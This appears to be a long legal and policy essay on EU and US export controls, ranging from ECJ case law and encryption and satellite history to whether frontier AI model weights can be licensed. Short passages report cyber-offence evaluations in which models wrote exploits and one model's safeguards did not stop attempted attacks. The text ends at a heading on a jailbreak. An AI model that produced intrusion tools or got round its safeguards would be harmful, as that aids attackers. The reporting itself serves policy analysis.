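Ten months after the compromise, the Court of Justice undermined the reasoning behind it. Fritz Werner, a German engineering company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya. In 1991 it applied to export a vacuum furnace there. Germany required licences for such furnaces because it feared Libya would use them to develop missiles, and it rejected the application. The company sued, and a Frankfurt court asked the Court of Justice whether commercial policy covered trade restrictions with foreign-policy aims.

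In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (European Court of Justice, 1995), the Court held that a measure whose effect is to prevent or restrict exports remains trade policy even if its purpose is security. Differences between governments' export controls would also disturb trade inside the Community. The Court added that a member state could not decide which measures fell under the common trade policy based on its own security needs. Otherwise, any government could take back a power it had transferred by citing security.

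The Court therefore classified export limits by their effect on trade. The EU can meet this test more easily than the one in Article 114, because an export ban does not have to help exports, whereas under Article 114 lawmakers must show that a restriction helps the internal market.

Germany nevertheless kept its licence requirement. Because commercial policy was an exclusive Community competence, national restrictions needed specific authorisation from the Community, and the Court found that authorisation in a 1969 regulation that allowed export limits on grounds of public security. The Court had already held in *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (European Court of Justice, 1991), a case about strategic goods in transit through Luxembourg, that public security includes a state's external security. In Werner, four years later, it accepted that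 a serious disturbance of foreign relations could affect that security too.

The European Court of Justice's judgment in Leifer (1995), delivered on the same day, arose from the prosecution of three men in Darmstadt over unlicensed exports to Iraq. The Court applied the same reasoning and added that governments have some discretion and may require an applicant to prove that the goods are for civilian use. Depending on conditions in the destination country, they may even refuse a licence because the goods are objectively suitable for military use. As Koutrakos summarises the case law, the restriction must still be appropriate and no stricter than necessary. That condition would matter a great deal for frontier models, because nearly all of them are suitable for some military use and a refusal on that ground alone could block almost any export.

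The Centro-Com case shows the limits of a government's discretion. In 1992 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro, with an exception for medical supplies. Centro-Com, an Italian company, sold such supplies with the necessary approval and asked to be paid from Yugoslav funds frozen at Barclays in London. Britain refused because, after reports that traders were abusing the exception, it had begun to release money only for goods exported from Britain.

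The English courts found the refusal lawful under British law, but the Court of Appeal referred the question about commercial policy to the European Court of Justice. In *R v HM Treasury and another, ex parte Centro-Com Srl* (European Court of Justice, 1997), the Court ruled against Britain. It held that member states keep their powers over foreign and security policy but must exercise them consistently with Community law. Because Italy had already checked the exports under common rules, Britain had to trust that check.

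Together the judgments gave the Community the power to make the rules on dual-use exports and left national governments wide discretion in applying them. A member state that restricted exports of model weights today would be making trade policy, whatever its motive, and would need permission under EU law.

### Why licensing stayed with member states

Exclusive competence normally prevents national governments from acting, but the Union may authorise them to act on its behalf or under its rules. EU export law does this on a large scale by setting common procedures and letting national authorities decide on applications.

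One reason is that deciding whether a Libyan foundry will make missile parts takes intelligence reports, diplomatic contacts and some knowledge of the customer, which governments have and are reluctant to share. Many also believed that member states perceive security differently. Koutrakos recounts that, in a separate case about Greece's trade embargo on its northern neighbour, Advocate General Jacobs called security "a matter of perception rather than hard fact". Jacobs concluded that each member state was better placed than the Community institutions to judge the dangers it faced, and that judges could review its assessment only to a very limited extent.

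Governments also feared that the Court would intrude on their foreign policy. Koutrakos thinks this fear was unfounded, and the judgments support his view. In Werner, the Court interpreted competence broadly but then gave Germany most of what it wanted.

Control over these exports can be divided even within a member state. In Belgium, the regions regulate them, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists separate Flemish and Walloon decrees. A European company that needed a licence to export a frontier model would apply to one of these national or regional authorities. The AI Office would have no formal part in the decision, even if it had already tested the model.

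### The regulations of 2000, 2009 and 2021

In May 1998 the Commission proposed replacing the two-part system with a single trade regulation containing the lists and guidelines. Member states liked most of the practical changes but were slow to accept the change of legal basis. They agreed in 2000, and each later regulation has kept trade policy as its legal basis. The treaty's commercial-policy article has been renumbered twice, from 113 to 133 and then to 207.

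| Regulation | Legal basis | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3381/94 | Article 113, with a separate foreign-policy decision | A common licensing procedure and a catch-all for weapons of mass destruction |
| 1334/2000 | Article 133 | The lists move into the regulation; rules on electronic transfers; a catch-all for military use in embargoed countries |
| 428/2009 | Article 133 | Controls on brokering and transit |
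| 2021/821 | Article 207 | Controls on cyber-surveillance and technical assistance; a new way for states to use each other's lists |

The rule on electronic transfers matters most for AI. The 1994 regulation defined an export as a customs procedure, which worked for physical goods but could not cover a file sent over a telephone line. Under the current definition, a company exports software or technology by sending it electronically outside the EU or making it available in electronic form to people there. A developer in Paris who uploads model weights for customers in Brazil would be exporting them, but would need a licence only if the weights were on a control list or fell under a catch-all provision.

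Hosted models are harder to classify. When a customer in Brazil queries a model hosted in Paris, the answers go to Brazil but the weights stay in France. The better view is that this is not an export of the weights, although an answer could itself be controlled technology, for example if it explained how to produce a listed toxin.

### Additions without Russia's agreement

For three decades the EU mostly copied the decisions of the international regimes into its own list. This became difficult after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Russia could block any change to the Wassenaar lists. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other member states adopted national lists for emerging technologies, which differed in wording and coverage.

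The Commission's White Paper of January 2024 proposed adding to the EU control list items that most regime members supported but a few had blocked. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* explains that the Commission identified a delegated act under Article 17(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation as a possible route. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts under powers the lawmakers have given it. The Commission used this route in September 2025. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes, and the update took effect in November.

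The new entries form a "500 series" that includes quantum computers, advanced computing chips and equipment for making semiconductors. In 1994 any government could have vetoed such additions, because the list was a foreign-policy instrument. By 2025 the Commission could add entries itself with the support of member states.

The same route might work for model weights, but with some legal risk. Article 17 ties changes in Annex I to commitments that states have accepted in the regimes. An entry that only Russia had blocked is clearly connected to those commitments, but an entry on weights that no regime had seriously discussed would be easier to challenge. The Commission might need the Parliament and Council to amend the regulation before adding weights.

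### €77.6 billion of authorised trade

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 25 June, gives the most recent figures, which are for 2024. Member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion that year, up from €71 billion in 2023 and equal to about 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports.

| Type of decision, 2024 | Number | Value |
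|---|---|---|
| EU general licences | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general licences | 23,406 | about €1 billion |
| Individual licences | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| All authorisations and notifications | 133,470 | €77.6 billion |
| Denials | 487 | €0.2 billion |

Global licences accounted for another €36.5 billion, the largest share by value. More than four-fifths of the transactions took place under general licences, so no official examined them one by one. Nearly all uses of the EU's general licences were for exports to a short list of partners such as the United States, Japan and Britain. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6 billion.

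The small number of denials is a poor measure of how strict the system is, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, and a licence may come with conditions. The figures also leave out exporters who should have applied and did not. Authorities recorded 270 infringements in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, which could mean more violations or better detection.

The report treats cyber-surveillance items separately. These are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data or communications. Member states received 320 applications to export them to 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 concerned systems for intercepting telecommunications and only 18 concerned intrusion software. The authorities issued 293 licences and 13 denials, down from 330 and 20 in 2023. They therefore issued more than twenty licences for every denial, under a part of the regulation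 that the Commission presents as a protection for human rights. Nobody outside the authorities can say whether that was too many without knowing who the buyers were.

The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls across the EU, or about 15 per member state. They work on uranium, lasers, chemicals and encryption, so few of them can be specialists in evaluating language models.

### Does Annex I cover model weights?

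No entry in Annex I appears to name AI model weights. The latest update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, lists no AI models among the update's main additions, which are more equipment for making semiconductors, a longer list of integrated circuits, certain software libraries for information security, technology for gas-turbine compressors, and some special materials.

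Older entries might cover a model indirectly. Since 2013 the Wassenaar lists, and later Annex I, have covered software "specially designed or modified" to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, which is roughly code that evades a computer's defences to extract data or take control. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote tools of this general kind in the Zero Energy test, but its developer designed it for a very wide range of tasks, so it was not "specially designed" for this one. A company that retrained a general model to do little except write exploits would find it much harder to argue that the entry did not apply, because it would have modified the software for that purpose.

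The result is similar for biology. Annex I lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, and it controls technology "required" to develop or produce them, meaning information peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled result. A general-purpose model that contains some information about microbiology probably falls outside this definition, but detailed production instructions that it generated for a foreign customer might be covered.

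The list is more useful for controlling what developers need to train models. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines for producing chips, and both Annex I and the Dutch national list cover such equipment. European governments can therefore influence who builds the hardware for frontier models, even though few of these models come from Europe.

### Catch-all articles and national lists

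Several articles of the Dual-Use Regulation can cover an unlisted model.

Article 4 applies if the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. It also covers military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, which mainly means building the item into weapons or using it to produce them. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. A German company that supplied model weights to a Russian missile designer would clearly be covered, even without the sanctions on Russia. It is less clear whether military end-use in China is covered, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo on China is a political declaration and the regulation refers to embargoes imposed by formal decisions.

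Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may serve internal repression or serious violations of human rights. It would probably not cover a general model that could sort intercepted messages for a secret police force, because the model was not specially designed for covert surveillance. It might cover a surveillance product built around that model.

Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items on its own for reasons of public security or human rights. This is the clearest route for a government that wants to license exports of model weights. Under Article 10, another member state can then rely on that published control to require a licence from its own exporters, if it tells them the item may be intended for a use of concern.

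*EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the lists that the Commission published in July. Spain's list covers quantum computers and surveillance systems, among other things, and the Dutch list concentrates on semiconductor equipment. Finland's list comes closest to AI because it covers high-performance chips such as GPUs and TPUs, along with related computers and technology. Lester's summary mentions no list that covers trained models.

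These articles are flexible, but they depend on someone knowing about the customer. An authority can warn a company that a named buyer works for a weapons programme, but it can hardly do so when the company releases a model's weights to everyone at once.

### Publication and the public domain

Annex I does not control technology or software "in the public domain", which here means made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Ordinary copyright does not count as a restriction. Open weights that anyone may download and pass on would normally qualify. Some developers attach conditions on use or redistribution, and whether those models qualify would depend on the terms.

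The exemption means that even a new entry for model weights would leave most published models uncontrolled. The entry would still cover weights that a company keeps secret or sends only to selected customers. On a literal reading, the exemption does not limit catch-all controls, because they apply to items outside Annex I, but this makes little practical difference once a file is on thousands of computers.

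It is harder to determine whether publishing the weights itself requires a licence. A developer might argue that publication puts the weights in the public domain, so no licence is ever needed. The Dutch government rejected a similar argument in 2012, when the virologist Ron Fouchier wanted to publish research on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The government required an export licence for the manuscript, and Fouchier obtained one under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether publishing the research had required a licence.

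If the Dutch government's position is right, a member state that had listed model weights could require a company to get a licence before publishing them. The state would have to act before the upload, so it would need to know that the upload was coming.

### Kimi K3

China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July.

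K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of writing exploits for flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24 per cent. K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. On AISI's 32-step range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. As in the Zero Energy test, the American models ran with their safeguards switched off.

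K3 was therefore well behind the frontier but still useful to an attacker. EU export law did not apply to its release because Moonshot was not exporting anything from the Union. A hospital technician and a criminal in Lyon could both download the weights without a licence, because the Dual-Use Regulation does not control imports. Adding model weights to Annex I the day before the release would not have changed this. Only China could have treated the release as an export from its own territory.

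The regulation could apply later if somebody in Europe changed the model and sent it abroad. Suppose a company in Munich retrained K3 to produce intrusion software and sold the result to a foreign police force. The new weights would be a separate, unpublished product, and the entry on intrusion software or one of the catch-all articles might well require a licence. If the company instead copied the original weights to a server in Brazil, the public-domain exemption would probably apply.

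Woodward and Rogoyski call the countries where frontier models originate "producer states", which in practice means the United States and China. Export controls on models give those two governments a power that the EU and national licensing authorities largely lack. Europeans who want to restrict a model like K3 have to rely on rules about its supply and use within the EU, and those who want access to an American model depend on the US government allowing its export.

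## How the United States moved encryption and satellites between departments

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of arms and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use items. Each department has its own list. Since the 1990s, presidents and Congress have moved encryption software and commercial satellites between the lists, so it is possible to compare how the two departments treated the same product. Software for breaking into computers is a useful third case because the proposed rules for it changed a great deal even though it stayed with Commerce throughout.

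### Two statutes and two lists

The State Department regulates everything on the US Munitions List through its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, applies the Export Administration Regulations and the Commerce Control List.

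Commerce's export controls long had a weak legal basis. GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, records that the Export Administration Act expired in August 1994 and that the President kept the regulations in force under a law on economic emergencies. Apart from a short interruption, the regulations depended on emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

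The Defense Department advises on licences in both systems, but the systems differ in how much they demand of an exporter.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Needed for nearly every export, even to close allies | Depend on the item, destination and user, with many exceptions |
| Foreign products with American parts | Controlled however small the part is | Usually controlled only above a set share of the product's value |
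| US arms embargo on China | Applies | Does not apply automatically |
| Congress | Receives notice of large sales | Receives no general notice of sales |

### Choosing a list and settling disputes

*Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, describes the Munitions List as covering items designed, adapted or modified for military use that have no predominant civil application. The President decides which list an item belongs on and can move it once its uses are mainly civilian.

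An exporter who is unsure which department controls an item can ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination. State decides after consulting Defense and Commerce, so it rules on the limits of its own authority. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the Munitions List.

State, Defense and Energy have 30 days to give their views on an application for a Commerce licence. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official takes up the case. A department that objects to the result can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet members and finally to the President. Defense can therefore delay a licence but cannot veto it.

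### The encryption transfer of 1996

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. For decades the State Department controlled most encryption products as munitions, because foreign armies and spies could use them to hide their communications from American intelligence. By the 1990s, banks and online shops needed the same products.

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of all encryption items to Commerce, except those designed or adapted for military use. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. Exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials judged most applications case by case against national security and foreign policy interests.

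Commerce normally exempts publicly available software and foreign products that contain little American content. It can also relax a control when foreign companies sell an equivalent product. The 1996 rule withheld all of these concessions from encryption and added the Justice Department to the agencies that reviewed applications. The bureau wrote that the transfer "maintains a continuity of controls".

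The main concession let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery" products, which let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. Companies had to show progress every six months to keep this permission. The usual limit had been 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many guesses as a 40-bit key. The concession soon lost much of its value, because in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

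Moving encryption to Commerce therefore changed which department was responsible much more than it changed the licensing criteria. It also did not immediately give industry a greater say. According to GAO, the rule was exempt from the usual advance notice and public comment because it concerned military and foreign affairs. Companies could comment only after it had taken effect.

### Bernstein and Junger

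Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. It showed that anyone could build an encryption system from a one-way hash function, a common mathematical tool that the export rules did not control. Bernstein thought it was absurd that the rules controlled encryption but not hash functions.

Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his work. It replied that he needed one for the academic paper, the program and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and the department then dropped its claim over the paper. After the transfer he added Commerce to the lawsuit and made the same constitutional objections. The district court ruled against both departments' regulations.

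In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling against Commerce by two votes to one. The case concerned source code, the human-readable text of a program, which other software must translate into object code, a series of ones and zeros, before a computer can run it. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that requiring a licence to publish source code was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow.

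The regulations lacked safeguards that might have made them constitutional. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide on an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a denial in court. The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority replied that code does not lose constitutional protection because it has some practical function. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who receive encryption code want to use it and have no interest in its ideas, so exporting it is more like handing over a tool than expressing ideas.

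The ruling was narrow. The majority did not decide whether object code is speech. It also noted that the government had not claimed that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, one of the few grounds on which courts might accept a prior restraint.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion favoring Bernstein later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the regulations, and the court sent the case back without a new ruling. In 2003 the district judge held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

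The other case has more weight as precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the regulation will reduce it "in a direct and material way". It sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

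Both cases limited what the government could do with source code, whichever department was in charge. Moving control of encryption to Commerce did not fix the constitutional defects, because Commerce had adopted much the same discretion and the same lack of judicial review.

### The liberalisation of 2000

The government announced a new encryption policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. The main changes were:

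- Companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country. For most products they first had to submit them for a technical review, and could export 30 days later unless the bureau objected.
- They could sell widely available retail products to foreign governments too. Other products still needed a licence for government customers.
- Programmers could publish open source code without a review if they emailed the bureau a copy or the web address.
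- Seven states that the US accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits.

In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait and the restrictions on government customers for the EU and eight other countries.

The same department had gone from licensing nearly everything to licensing rather little in just over three years. The timing suggests the lawsuits helped, since the new rules removed most of the burden Bernstein and Junger had complained about. But the bureau also had to implement changes to the Wassenaar lists, and it noted companies' concern that the EU might let encryption move freely among its members and other countries, which would have put American exporters at a disadvantage.

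Industry had much more influence than in 1996. According to Steptoe and Johnson (2000), the Bureau of Export Administration sent selected industry groups a revised draft with several further concessions before publication. The bureau's file on the published rule includes comments from IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems and Citigroup. Such consultation came more naturally to a department responsible for promoting trade, though it favoured companies that could afford export lawyers.

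The effect of the liberalisation on security is much harder to judge. Online commerce depends on strong encryption, but intelligence agencies presumably lost access to some messages. The public cannot weigh that benefit against that loss. Clinton's 1996 order stated that officials could not discuss the foreign availability of encryption in public or in court without risking disclosing classified information.

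### Why Congress moved satellites to the State Department

A commercial communications satellite can carry television or military messages. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the State Department controlled such satellites as arms for most of the period after 1976. President Clinton moved them to the Commerce Department in March 1996. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes his reasons as chiefly commercial, although his administration also hoped that cooperation in space would persuade China to tighten controls on its missile exports.

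In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed. The satellite's manufacturer, Loral, joined an inquiry that the insurers had demanded. Investigators later accused Loral and another company, Hughes, of helping China, without permission, understand its rocket failures, and both paid large fines. Members of Congress blamed the looser controls at the Commerce Department. In October 1998 Clinton signed a defence bill that returned control of satellite exports to the State Department from March 1999.

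This was a doubtful reason for changing departments. The crash came a month before the transfer to Commerce, not shortly after it, as Hoffner says. The violations also mainly concerned information about the rocket, which the satellite licences did not cover. A stricter rule on satellites would not have closed that gap, although closer supervision of the engineers' meetings might have.

The 1998 law also took away the President's power to move satellites between departments again. In 2012, the Departments of Defense and State told Congress that satellites and related items were the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to treat as arms. The 1998 law also specified which launch activities officials had to monitor. For a launch in Russia, the manufacturer had to guard a special table for holding the satellite even after engineers had attached the satellite to the rocket.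 Yet the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

The departments recommended moving ordinary communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites to Commerce. They acknowledged that a country with little experience in space could use them for basic military communications or to jam other satellites. But foreign companies sold similar satellites, and the departments judged that Commerce's controls could deal with the remaining risk.

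Congress agreed, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in November 2014. Commerce kept the ban on sales to China, which the move might otherwise have ended, by creating a new category of satellite items and applying the arms embargo to it. Kevin Wolf, a senior Commerce official during the reform, later said Congress had made this a legal condition.

### Did State Department control cost American companies the market?

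The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites an earlier study that found the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 to 41 per cent after the transfer. It estimated that companies lost $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR. European manufacturers had begun to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts and so needed no American permission.

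Other accounts give quite different figures. The Space Review reports a fall from 83 to 50 per cent and attributes a significant part of it to export rules. Breaking Defense cites a CSIS estimate for all space commerce and an industry estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009. Hoffner extends the series to 2013, when the State Department still controlled satellites.

| Source | US share before the 1999 transfer | US share afterwards |
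|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% on average | 50% |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% by 2008 |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 69% (2013) |

Hoffner argues that the rules did not cause the fall. The technology bubble burst in 2000, and several American satellite companies went bankrupt or cancelled their plans. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the order. Many of the satellites behind the high figures for 1996 to 1998 were therefore ordered when, by Hoffner's account, the State Department was in charge.

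The argument about delays is only partly convincing. Given the delays, the 1999 transfer can hardly explain a fall in revenue in 1999 or 2000. But revenue from 2002 to 2005 would include satellites that customers ordered after the transfer, when ITAR should have begun to hurt sales. Hoffner also treats State's control as unbroken before 1996, whereas The Space Review describes a separate period from 1993 to 1996, when jurisdiction was different.

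The recovery is better evidence for Hoffner. The American share reached 69 per cent while State still had control, which suggests that State's control was not enough to drive customers away permanently. The ITAR-free satellites were also less of a threat than they seemed. The most profitable of them, the Spacebus 4000 from the French company Thales, turned out to contain American parts that suppliers had exported without licences. By 2013 Thales had abandoned the whole line.

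The State Department's control of satellite exports probably did lose companies some sales, since they needed more licences and their customers had to accept American control over resale. The estimate of $588 million a year in losses is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from companies that wanted looser rules. Hoffner puts the losses at about 1 per cent of US space revenue, but 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales.

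The security benefit is even less certain. Hoffner recommends research into how far the controls slowed China's space programme, which suggests that nobody knew by 2020. The evidence is clearer that a classification set by statute is slower to change. The White House loosened the encryption rules in three years, but Congress took about fifteen to reverse its decision on satellites.

### Intrusion software: a new rule without a new department

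In 2013, the Wassenaar states adopted controls on intrusion software to restrict the sale of surveillance tools to repressive governments. The controls covered tools for generating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it.

BIS published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in May 2015. ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* explains that the draft would have required a licence to export cybersecurity items anywhere except Canada, with much narrower exceptions than before. Until then, BIS had allowed companies to export many of these items under its encryption rules.

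Security researchers objected that the draft would obstruct defensive security work. If a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's software and wrote an exploit to demonstrate it, the researcher could have needed a licence to send the company the exploit's technical details. Discussing those details with an Indian colleague in the same office could also have required a licence, because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Attackers might have found the flaw too by the time a licence arrived.

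Companies and civil-society groups opposed the draft. The digital rights group that had cracked the 56-bit key filed *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015), and the Open Technology Institute (2015) filed joint comments with other groups and a computer scientist who studied internet controls. In 2016 the government abandoned the draft and went back to the other Wassenaar states, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

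The American rule followed in October 2021, published in the Federal Register as *Information Security Controls* (2021). Its Authorized Cybersecurity Exports exception lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a licence, with limits for some countries, government customers and uses. The law firm article *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021) quotes the Commerce Department's aim to ensure that American companies are "not fueling authoritarian practices". Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports that the rule's start date then moved to 7 March 2022.

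Lawyers did not think the new exception had solved the problem. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described it as so dependent on the facts of each export that it would help with only a narrow range of transactions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items* (2021) warned of considerable complexity for the security industry. An independent researcher is less able than a large company to pay someone to work through the conditions.

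The researchers had more influence than Bernstein had in 1996 because BIS asked for comments before its rule took effect. Consultation also delayed the American rule, which came nearly eight years after the Wassenaar agreement. The underlying problem was that the draft described defenders' work in the same words as attackers' work, and changing the department would not have solved it.

### Copying weights and controlling chips

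Like encryption software, model weights cannot be recalled after publication. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. A licence requirement would come too late for weights already published, whichever department administered it.

The comparison is weaker for weights that a company keeps secret. Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and a competent foreign mathematician could have written something similar. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but very few organisations could train the model from scratch. An export control on unpublished weights might therefore delay foreign rivals longer than the encryption controls did, if nobody steals the file and no competitor catches up.

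Companies can also sell the use of a model while keeping its weights, which lets them monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A licensing department could make such measures a condition of foreign access. This would have made little sense for encryption in the 1990s, because companies usually had to give customers the program and could do little if one of them misused it.

Training hardware is more like a satellite, since chips have to cross a border physically and only a few companies make the best ones. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. But chips are much easier to hide than satellites, which companies launched in small numbers and sometimes under armed guard. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million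 worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they don't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

The court cases do not settle whether publishing weights is speech. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code, so they seem closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion. A developer could reply that researchers study weights and publish them to share their work. If a court accepted this argument, the government could still impose controls that met the test in *Junger*. It could cite the Zero Energy results as evidence of a real danger, which is more than it offered in *Bernstein*. It would find it harder to show that a licence requirement reduces that danger if a foreign company has already published a model of similar ability.

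## The 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department has twice used export law to restrict AI models themselves, rather than the chips that run them. In January 2025 it put the weights of the largest models on its control list, but it dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models. In response, Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and neither was available to the public again for nearly three weeks.

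### The model-weight rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips, or the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to any destination in the world. This threshold was ten times the one at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. According to Steptoe, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

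The weights received their own entry on the Commerce Control List, with the classification number (ECCN) 4E091. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in AGORA, also covered weights trained abroad in a data centre with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned versions. Companies headquartered in certain partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met security guidelines. Cloud providers that helped other foreign companies train such a model were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it.

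The entry controlled copies of the weights, so it did not cover foreign customers who used a hosted model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though most accounts treat the rule as ending with the announcement. The entry was therefore still on the list in June 2026, but unenforced. Commerce did not use it against Anthropic, and doing so would have achieved little, since Anthropic's customers did not have the weights.

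### From 12 June to 1 July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's newest models were Fable 5, sold to the public, and Mythos 5, intended for selected organisations. Anthropic said Fable had the stronger safeguards.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models covered by the order for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

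On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not exempt Fable, so Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had weaker safeguards. Commerce apparently based the exemption on who the users were, which it could do for a short list of companies but not for Fable's customers.

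Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable was back on public sale the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that Anthropic was then working with the government to extend Mythos access to foreign partners.

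### What officials and Anthropic said about the jailbreak

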